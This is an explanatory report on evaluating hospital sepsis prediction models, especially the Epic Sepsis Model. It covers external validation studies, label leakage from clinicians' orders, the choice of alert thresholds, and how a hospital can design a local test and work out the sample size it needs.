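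Developers can measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from the pattern of testing instead of the test values. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes control analyses that do this for its model. A supplier that has run such analyses can give a hospital some idea of how the model would perform if the hospital's testing habits differ from those where the model was built.

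### Data fields and equipment

Someone has to connect each of a model's inputs to a field in the local EHR. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues matched each input of version 2 to a local equivalent and replaced blank entries for oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. This is sensible if staff always record oxygen when they give it. But if nurses at another hospital record it in a field that isn't connected to the model, a patient who needs four litres of oxygen a minute to keep a blood oxygen level of 94% would look the same as one who has that level without extra oxygen. The software would report no error, because a blank entry is a valid input.

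Fields can also change within one hospital. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models year by year on records that spanned a change of EHR system in 2008. Models trained on the raw fields lost accuracy quickly after the change. Models whose inputs combined fields with the same clinical meaning lost much less, because a new heart rate field could be added to the existing "heart rate" group and the model could keep using it. Field names and codes also differ between hospitals, so a model built on grouped inputs should be easier to move.

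Even correct fields can contain different data at different times. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model at the University of Michigan that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. They developed it using a research database that receives entries between a day and a week after staff make them, then built a separate feed for live use with a delay of less than eight hours. Staff sometimes backdate vital signs, so the database can show an 8 a.m. reading that was not in the record at 8 a.m.

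The model's AUROC was 0.778 on stored data from 2019–2020 and 0.767 in live use on 26,864 encounters in 2020–2021. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted risks and is better when lower, rose from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues estimated that most of the loss came from the way the data reached the model, even though the live test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The drop in AUROC is small, but it shows that a developer's test on stored records can be slightly optimistic even when the model stays at its own hospital.

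Equipment affects what a test result means. *Impact of a Mental Health Diagnosis on Emergency Department Adherence* lists the SEP-1 lactate cut-off of 2.0 mmol/L beside a laboratory reference range of 0.5 to 2.2, so a result of 2.1 would be within the laboratory's normal range but count as a sign of organ failure under SEP-1. Laboratories set their ranges to suit their own analysers and methods, and a model with a fixed cut-off does not adjust for these differences.

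Some measurements are also unavailable in parts of a hospital. The full SOFA score uses oxygen levels in arterial blood, which emergency departments do not routinely measure, so the *BIOSEP* protocol substitutes a reading from a finger sensor. The scanner and markings that identify the hospital affect images, and an image classifier can learn to recognize either instead of the disease.

### How staff treat patients

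Many models use treatment as an input. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who studied version 1 of the Epic score, suspects that some of its inputs encode doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. If a score rises when a doctor orders a blood culture, it will look accurate in a study without giving that doctor any new information. It will also behave differently at a hospital where staff order cultures earlier, later or for more patients.

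Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 for this by keeping only the scores from before staff acted. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not lose significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis, which the lactate result does not fully support. The AUPRC rose to 0.38 in the lactate analysis, which suggests that those patients may have been sicker on average, so case mix could explain some of the fall in AUROC.

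Wong and colleagues found stronger evidence in the model's favour at four health systems. When they moved the deadline to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so version 2 does not seem to depend heavily on the doctor having already acted.

The outcome definition also depends on treatment. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is recorded as not having had it. If the model flagged that patient, the study counts a correct alert as a false one. A hospital that is quick to give antibiotics will record more sepsis than a more hesitant one with identical patients. Alerts can also increase recorded sepsis by prompting staff to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, although the rate of sepsis did not change at their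 sites after version 2 went live.

The Adult Sepsis Event depends on treatment in another way, because its criteria for heart and lung dysfunction require the patient to have received intensive treatment. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out that this biases the count towards patients with access to intensive care.

The Mass General Brigham figures fit this. At the academic hospitals, the definition found 72% as many cases as Sepsis-3 (2,427 against 3,354). At the critical access hospitals, it found 30% as many (31 against 102). Small hospitals often transfer their sickest patients, which would also reduce the number of days of antibiotics they record. A model trained on this definition at a large academic hospital would therefore learn to predict an outcome that a small hospital seldom records, even when its patients have sepsis.

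### Where to set the alert threshold

The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and the reverse would have given Emory's staff many more false alerts.

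Each health system had tuned version 2 to its own data, which changes how the scores are spread. Dutta and colleagues also caution that a score of 60 on the 0 to 100 scale does not mean a 60% risk.

One hospital may need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The software can't identify on arrival which patients will be admitted, so a hospital would have to set thresholds by location. A threshold of 18 would have triggered an alert at some point for 36% of the patients admitted through the emergency department, or about 92 patients a day across the health system. Staff would have had to assess about five of them for each true case. Whether that workload is acceptable depends on how many staff are available, which no developer can know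 in advance.

### Questions for the supplier

Dutta and colleagues note that Epic makes full details of how it developed version 2 available to its customers. A hospital can ask any supplier for the same details, which are most useful when they include numbers.

- Outcome definition: Which rule decided who had the condition, and what event marks its onset? What are the AUROC and PPV under the definition our hospital reports?
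- Case mix: Did the test include people who went home from the emergency department? What is the AUROC for the patients we would actually score?
- Prevalence: How common was the condition in the training data and in the test data, before and after any exclusions?
- Tests: Which results must be available before a score is reliable, and how many cases did the study leave out for lack of them? How much accuracy remains if the model cannot use the pattern of testing?
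- Data fields: Who connects the inputs to our records, what does the software do with a blank field, and did the accuracy figures come from live data or a research database?
- Treatment: Does the model use orders for cultures, antibiotics or lactate? How accurate is it if we count only the scores from before the first such order?
- Equipment: Which scanners, analysers and sensors produced the training data, and has anyone tested the model on ours?
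- Alert threshold: How did you choose the recommended threshold, and how many alerts a day would it produce at a hospital of our size?

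## The Epic sepsis score and the tests that disputed it

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals already had. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Their study started a dispute over which patients and which scores a fair test should count.

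### How Epic built version 1

Version 1 is a logistic regression fitted with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero to limit overfitting. Epic fitted it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include patient characteristics, laboratory results, radiology and medication. Dutta and colleagues note that the weights are fixed, so every hospital gets the same ones and can adjust little besides the alert threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 out of 100.

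To fit the weights, Epic had to decide which past patients had had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, explained Epic's rule in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to a clinician's first intervention, such as ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. Under Epic's rule, as under Sepsis-3, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having had it.

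By mid-2021, 170 Epic customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the score, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the Michigan researchers attributed this wide use to loose federal regulation and to how easily the score fits into the EHR. Epic published its accuracy figures, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 in tests at three sites, on a website for customers. Patel and colleagues note that Epic gave no single estimate within that range.

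Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, was an Epic customer. Singh chaired the committee that oversaw its use of machine learning, and he became curious about products whose suppliers disclosed little about how well they worked.

### What the Michigan researchers counted

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, analysed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the Adult Sepsis Event criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. The second rule is close to SEP-1. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

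The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, so an alert for a patient who already met the criteria could not count as a successful prediction. The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), and its margin above chance (0.5) was between half and three-fifths smaller than in Epic's figures. The researchers also found that the score was poorly calibrated.

Michigan Medicine had set its alert threshold at 6. The published results at that threshold are enough to rebuild the full table of counts.

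| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and did not flag 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without it, a specificity of 83%. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. An alert therefore raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7%, the rate across all stays, to 12%. The negative predictive value was 95%, compared with 93% for a score that never flagged anyone.

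Over the 319 days of the study, the score would have flagged about 22 patients a day, two or three of whom had sepsis. Even if staff assessed each patient only the first time the score reached 6, they would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for this strategy, but the counts in the table support eight, which is also Singh's figure.) If staff reassessed patients every time the score crossed that threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case.

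### The 183 patients treated late

A sepsis alert is most useful when doctors have not already started treatment, so the Michigan researchers checked which patients had received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the score flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics by then. Of the 1,709 it did not flag, about 680, or 40%, had not.

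| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The 183 patients are about 21% of those whose treatment was late and 7% of everyone with sepsis. The 21% figure is the fairer measure of what the score could have added. Several news reports wrongly said that the score caught only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed.

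Still, only one alert in 38 concerned a patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. We also can't tell from this count how many of the 183 would have been treated earlier, because that depends on how long before onset each alert came and whether staff acted on it. Doctors treated 78% of the flagged sepsis patients in time, compared with 60% of the others, so the score tended to pick out patients whom doctors were already treating.

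### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the conclusions. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital needs to do before going live. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, who need fewer false alarms.

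This argument has some force, because a score with a low AUROC can still be useful at the top of its range if the few patients with the highest scores are very likely to be ill. In a study of five hospitals in one health system, reported by EHRIntelligence, the score was more specific at thresholds of 8 to 10 than three standard sepsis checklists, including SOFA. It also missed more true cases than SOFA did and identified them later.

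But tuning the threshold cannot raise the AUROC, and a higher threshold would have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range.

Epic's stronger argument was that the score is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise. It said that in live use the score would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Epic also pointed out that some false alerts are for patients who are deteriorating for other reasons. A nurse's visit to such a patient is still useful, but the PPV for sepsis counts the alert as false. The Michigan study did not measure how often such alerts occurred.

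Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs it used. This access helps hospitals that have bought the software, but not outside researchers who want to check Epic's accuracy figures.

Finally, Epic cited patients' outcomes, saying that the score was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis in a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. In September 2021, Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that linked its sepsis warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that other researchers found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Even a clear improvement in care would not show that the score ranks patients well,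 because an alert can help by reminding staff to look for sepsis.

Singh accepted that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". The two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and he argued that a definition based on billing codes was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

The 2021 study established that, under a definition of sepsis close to those federal agencies use, version 1 missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan Medicine and seven of every eight alerts were false. Epic did not dispute these counts and relied on one of them itself. The study did not establish why the AUROC was so far below Epic's. Moving the model to a new hospital or changing the definition could have lowered it, and only a test that applied Epic's definition to Michigan's patients could have separated the two causes. A study at one health system also could not show how version 1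 would perform elsewhere.

### Scores from before the doctor acted

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, studied whether the score alerted doctors to anything they did not already suspect. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the point when a clinician had probably recognised the illness.

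In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first was most often a lactate test. Typically, doctors ordered antibiotics 55 minutes before the criteria were met, blood cultures 46 minutes before and lactate tests 43 minutes before. A score that a study counts as coming before sepsis can therefore still come after the doctor has acted.

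The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, and moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at threshold 6 | PPV at threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC in the middle row is close to the 2021 result. According to the university's announcement, the 2021 study excluded scores from after a clinician intervened, but Kamran and colleagues write that it counted scores up to the onset of sepsis, and the similar AUROCs support their description. The 2021 study also left out stays in which staff could have received alerts, while the 2024 study kept them. The similar results suggest that live alerts did not distort the figures much.

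In the bottom row, the score ranked patients no better than chance. A PPV of 5% is also about what staff would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis.

In the top row, the same score on the same patients has an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.62, depending on which scores count. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 lies between them, so a different counting rule could explain the whole gap even if the model lost no accuracy at the new hospital. This does not prove that Epic counted late scores.

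### How an antibiotic order raises the score

Version 1 uses medication data, including antibiotics, as an input. Suppose an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.6 (an invented figure) and, for simplicity, that the score is a percentage risk. In a logistic regression, this weight multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5. At 2 p.m. a patient has a score of 2, well below the alert threshold of 6. At 2:05 the doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the software recalculates. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.10, and the new score of 9 triggers an alert. At 3 p.m. a blood test shows organ dysfunction and the patient meets the sepsis criteria.

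A researcher who counts every score before 3 p.m. will record a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, even though the alert told the doctor about a decision they had already made. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome.

Test orders can reflect a doctor's suspicion in the same way. When Kamran and colleagues tested the orders separately, the AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they kept only scores from before the blood culture. It was almost unchanged, at 0.61, when they kept only scores from before fluids. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would explain the difference.

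The fall is also partly due to timing, because scores from before the first order come early in the stay, when less information is available. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at that point, compared with 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, so it could not learn from doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the earlier cut-off, while the Epic score's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this comparison, about 0.09 of the Epic score's 0.15 loss came from the difficulty of predicting so early, and 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians' actions.

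The counting method may also have made the score look worse than it was in the earlier test. Patients who went home without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and could produce a high score at any time, whereas half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. Taking each patient's highest score therefore gives those without sepsis more time to reach a high one, which may be why an AUROC could fall below 0.5. Doctors also order lactate tests for reasons other than sepsis, so the first order does not always mark when they began to suspect it.

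These objections weaken the claim that version 1 is no better than chance before doctors act, but they do not show that it works as an early warning. By the researchers' figures, it flagged one in five sepsis patients before the first order, and the simple model without any data on doctors' orders did about as well as version 1 even at the later cut-off.

### Nine hospitals, one score

Michigan might have been an unusually difficult place for the score to work. A research letter published in 2023 tested the score at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers. The table lists the hospitals in order of increasing sepsis prevalence.

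| Hospital | Encounters | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The score performed below Epic's range at every hospital. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such scores may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

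The explanation is plausible and consistent with how case mix affects any AUROC, but the evidence for it is thin. The link with prevalence rests mainly on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, prevalence and AUROC are only weakly related, and hospital H has a low AUROC despite average sepsis prevalence. Nine hospitals are also too few to show whether sepsis, cancer or multiple illness matters most, since the three are likely to occur together.

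Hospitals A and B had 41% of the encounters but about 59% of the sepsis cases. Most patients with sepsis in this network were therefore at hospitals where the score ranked patients barely better than chance.

These nine results are most of the data behind the pooled AUROC of 0.65 in Patel and colleagues' review. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the Epic score, so at least one test did better and matched the top of Epic's own range.

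### Two county emergency departments

Harris Health, the public health system in Houston, switched on version 1 in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan study. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined how the model's alerts performed during 2023 in the emergency departments of the system's two hospitals, Ben Taub and Lyndon B. Johnson, using the Sepsis-3 definition and the threshold of 6.

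Of 145,885 encounters, 5,433 (3.7%) involved sepsis at some point in the stay. The alert appeared in 7,183 encounters, of which 2,253 involved sepsis. The PPV over the whole stay was therefore 31%, so encounters with an alert were about eight times as likely as average to involve sepsis.

In half of the 2,253 encounters, the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the median warning time was zero. At most 1,126 patients, or 21% of those with sepsis, had an alert before it began. Part of the delay may come from how Harris Health delivered the alerts, since a pop-up appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

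Ostermayer and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of the alert. The PPV is 550 correct alerts out of 7,183. The sensitivity is less reliable because they divided the 550 by 3,730 cases, a total that leaves out 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six hours but includes every unflagged patient with sepsis, whenever it began. Dividing by all 5,433 cases gives 10%. They also reported that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which does not match the 550. The conclusion that the alerts came too late to help much does not depend on which count is right, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

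Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many had low incomes, and Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences probably contributed to the poor result. They did not report the alert's accuracy by race, and sepsis was about as common among white patients (3.8%) as among Hispanic patients (4.0%), so the study does not test this idea. The different definition of sepsis is a likelier contributor, because Epic did not train version 1 on Sepsis-3. The alerts were also live throughout the study and may have increased recorded sepsis, which would have made the score look better than it was.

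Ostermayer and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so the pooled AUROC of 0.65 does not include their study, the largest published test of version 1 in county emergency departments.

### Version 1 in 2026

There appears to be no public count of the organisations still running version 1. The figure of 170 customers dates from 2021, and Epic has since moved customers towards a replacement. In June 2022 Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that it had released an updated model the previous autumn and was helping hospitals implement it, though Dutta and colleagues date the release of version 2 to November 2022. In 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues described version 2 as in use at hundreds of US hospitals.

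STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, published five years after the Michigan study, says that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. Some hospitals probably still use it. Harris Health decided to adopt it after the criticism, when version 2 was already available. Switching may also take a small hospital years, because Epic recommends training version 2 on at least 35,000 of a hospital's own encounters.

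## Testing a model on local patients

A local test compares a model's scores with what happened to the hospital's own patients. The model stays unchanged, because refitting it would produce a different, untested model. Riley and colleagues divide the work into five steps: obtain a suitable dataset, calculate a prediction for every patient, measure the predictions' accuracy, measure their clinical usefulness, and report the results. Most of the decisions come in the first and third steps, where the hospital chooses whom to include, what counts as a case, and which of a patient's many scores to judge. Any of these choices can change the AUROC by more than the 0.03 to 0.05 that models typically lose at a new hospital, so the team should write them down before seeing any results.

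### Choosing the patients

The test group should be everyone who would get a score if the hospital switched the model on. For a ward alert, that means all adults on the wards over a continuous period, including those with short stays or incomplete records. An existing research dataset is cheaper but often has its own entry rules. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a British health study limited to people aged 40 to 69, so it can't be used to test how a model performs in younger or older patients.

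The test has to leave out patients the model had no chance to warn about. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The researchers excluded 119 hospitalisations in which the first score came at the onset of sepsis. The model flagged 650 of the remaining 1,049 cases, a sensitivity of 62%. Counting the 119 as missed would lower the sensitivity to 56%. A hospital should report both figures, because its staff will also treat patients like those excluded.

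Two months of data may be enough to count cases, but a test run only in late summer gives little evidence of how the model will perform in winter, when respiratory infections bring in more patients who look as if they have sepsis.

### Choosing the outcome definition

A hospital can test a model using the developer's outcome definition or its own. If it uses the developer's, a fall in AUROC cannot come from a change of definition. This check was missing from the dispute over version 1. The hospital's own definition matches the cases its staff and regulators count. Testing with both takes little extra work, because the model's scores stay the same and only the labels change. A hospital that has time for only one should use its own.

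Local records may not support either definition exactly. The Charité hospital in Berlin had no laboratory cultures in its research data, so researchers there treated at least three days of antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection. The Tufts researchers measured organ dysfunction with quick SOFA, a three-item bedside score, instead of the full SOFA score. Substitutions like these can change who counts as a case, so they should be reported with the results.

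Every automatic rule also mislabels some patients. Wong and colleagues describe doctors' review of the records as the standard for judging such rules, and note that Sepsis-3 software agrees with it imperfectly. No hospital can review thousands of records by hand, but two clinicians could read the records of a random sample of, say, 50 flagged patients without a sepsis label and 50 unflagged patients. The clinicians should not see the model's scores, which might influence their judgement.

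### Past records or silent running

Testing a model on past records is quick and cheap, and the records may cover years of cases. However, someone has to reconstruct which data the software would have had at each moment. Some products also calculate scores only inside the supplier's system, so testing them on past records can be impossible without the supplier's help.

Silent running avoids the reconstruction and does not affect care. It takes longer, though a large system can finish quickly. The Tufts hospitals collected 31,951 hospitalisations in 11 weeks of running version 2 silently. It is sensible to test a model on past records first, which may be enough to reject a poor one, and then run a promising one silently.

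In either kind of test, the team should handle missing inputs as the live software would. If the developer specifies a method for filling blanks, Riley and colleagues advise testing that method first. Dropping every patient with a blank field would test the model on patients with more complete records than those it will be used for.

A test that begins after the alerts go live is weaker, because the alerts can affect which patients count as cases. Running the model silently does not fully solve this problem at a hospital that already uses another sepsis alert, because the old alert still influences care.

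### Scores that come too late

In every test, the team should at least discard scores recorded after the onset of sepsis. A stricter test also discards scores recorded after the first order for cultures, antibiotics or lactate. The team should report both results, because the looser test measures whether the model predicts sepsis before onset and the stricter one measures whether it gives doctors new information. For version 2, the team should also follow Epic's blood-count rule and state how many cases it removes.

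An alert that comes before onset may still come too late. At Tufts the median warning was two hours, but a quarter of the flagged patients had 45 minutes or less. A hospital that needs an hour to send a nurse, take blood and start treatment can count an alert as a success only if it comes at least an hour before onset.

### One patient with many scores

Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at 30 and the software scores each patient once an hour. One patient meets the sepsis criteria 12 hours after arrival. In the table, each score is judged by whether sepsis begins within the next four hours.

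| Hours after arrival | Score | Alert | Sepsis within 4 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | No | No | Correct |
| 2 | 35 | Yes | No | False alert |
| 3 | 33 | Yes | No | False alert |
| 4 | 18 | No | No | Correct |
| 5 | 15 | No | No | Correct |
| 6 | 14 | No | No | Correct |
| 7 | 20 | No | No | Correct |
| 8 | 28 | No | Yes | Missed |
| 9 | 34 | Yes | Yes | True alert |
| 10 | 26 | No | Yes | Missed |
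| 11 | 38 | Yes | Yes | True alert |

Encounter-level scoring counts a patient with sepsis as one success if the score reached 30 at any time before onset. This patient's score did so ten hours before. Prediction-level scoring evaluates each of the 11 scores separately. Four scores came within four hours of sepsis, and two of those triggered alerts, a sensitivity of 50%. The model gave four alerts in all, and two were correct, a PPV of 50%.

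If another patient, who does not have sepsis, has a score that reaches 30 three times, the model has flagged two patients, one of whom has sepsis, so its PPV by encounter is 50%. It has produced seven alerts, two of which are correct, so its PPV by prediction is 29%.

The Tufts researchers applied both methods to the same hospitalisations. The encounter-level analysis gave an AUROC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The prediction-level analysis, with an eight-hour window, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

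Part of that gap comes from how they calculated the lower figure. They averaged the AUROCs for each hour after admission, so each AUROC compared patients at the same point in their stay. Most studies pool scores from all hours, which raises the AUROC of a model that gives high scores early, when sepsis is most common. In the Tufts data, 72% of cases began within 12 hours. This may help explain why Wong and colleagues found higher prediction-level AUROCs for the same product, although their hospitals had also trained it on local data.

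Encounter-level scoring has its own weakness, because patients who stay longer have more chances of a high score. This may also have affected the 2024 Michigan test of version 1. If each score had an independent 1% chance of reaching the threshold in a patient without sepsis, the software would flag 15% of such patients over four hours (16 scores) and 62% over a day (96 scores). Real scores change slowly, so the difference would be smaller but would not disappear.

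In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured how the evaluation method changes a sepsis model's AUROC. They applied a model trained on American intensive care data to 40,132 intensive care admissions at the Charité. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they evaluated every hourly score with a six-hour window, and about the same when they used only each patient's highest score. They then paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and cut off the first patient's record at the hour when the second became ill. The AUROC for highest scores rose by 0.08, because patients without sepsis no longer had extra time to reach a high score.

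The bias can also make the AUROC too high. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, which gave the model few chances to flag them wrongly. The researchers argue that this inflated the encounter-level AUROC. A hospital should therefore report how long patients with and without sepsis were under observation, so that readers can judge whether the AUROC is likely to be too high or too low.

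Do and colleagues also tried a common research method that takes one score from each patient at a fixed time before onset. With scores taken six hours before onset, the AUROC was 0.61. No ward can use a model this way, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

Encounter-level figures suit a hospital that will act once per patient, for example by adding flagged patients to a watch list, while prediction-level figures suit one where a nurse must respond to each alert. Do and colleagues prefer to evaluate every score because doctors want to know how likely sepsis is when an alert appears. A local test can include both sets of figures, since they come from the same data.

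### Silencing repeated alerts

Most hospitals silence repeat alerts about a patient for a set period, and a local test should apply the same rule. In the example above, an eight-hour silence after the alert at hour 2 would remove the alerts at hours 3 and 9 but keep the one at hour 11. If the first alert had come at hour 4, the silence would have lasted until sepsis began, and staff would have received no alert in the final four hours.

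The Tufts researchers think this happened often in their data. When they simulated an eight-hour silence, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. In Berlin, at a threshold that caught 80% of cases, a four-hour silence cut alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 per patient per hour, or from about 13 to 3 a day. Silencing makes the workload manageable, but a hospital needs to check that it does not remove important alerts.

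### Measures to report

The team should report AUROC with a confidence interval, but staff will need other figures more. For each threshold under consideration, the team should also report sensitivity, specificity, PPV, warning time and the number of patients flagged per day on each unit. The number of patients flagged is the easiest to compare with the number of nurses available.

Calculating the same figures separately for each patient group often shows problems that are not visible in the overall figures. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 in patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. At the threshold of 25, the model wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of cases. That sensitivity estimate is uncertain because the group had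 only 54 cases.

If staff will see a predicted risk, the test also needs a calibration plot, which shows how often the outcome occurred at each level of predicted risk. Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve over the whole range. Many studies instead divide patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot ten points, which can hide errors. In Riley and colleagues' heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so the points gave little sign that the model overestimated risk above that level. They also advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a traditional check of calibration, because its result depends on the grouping and the sample size and does not measure the size of the error.

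For the fourth step, clinical usefulness, Riley and colleagues use net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones at a chosen threshold.

### How many patients the test needs

A test on too few patients can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) replaces general rules about sample size with a calculation for each model. The researcher chooses how precisely to estimate four measures: the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the net benefit. The researcher then calculates the sample size needed for each measure, and the study needs at least the largest of the four.

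The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) is the simplest. It divides the number of patients who had the condition by the number the model predicted, so a value of 1 means that the total was right. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, which treats a model that predicts twice too many cases and one that predicts half too few as equally wrong. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance from one sample to another, is approximately:

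SE(log O/E) = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

Here p is the prevalence and n is the number of patients. Solving for n gives:

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

With a prevalence of 3% and a target standard error of 0.1, the test needs 0.97 / (0.03 × 0.01), or about 3,200 patients, of whom 97 would have the condition. If the model's true ratio is 1, a test of this size would usually give a result between 0.82 and 1.22. Halving the standard error requires four times as many patients.

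| Prevalence | Patients (cases) for a standard error of 0.1 | Patients (cases) for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 (99) | 39,600 (396) |
| 3% | 3,233 (97) | 12,933 (388) |
| 7% | 1,329 (93) | 5,314 (372) |

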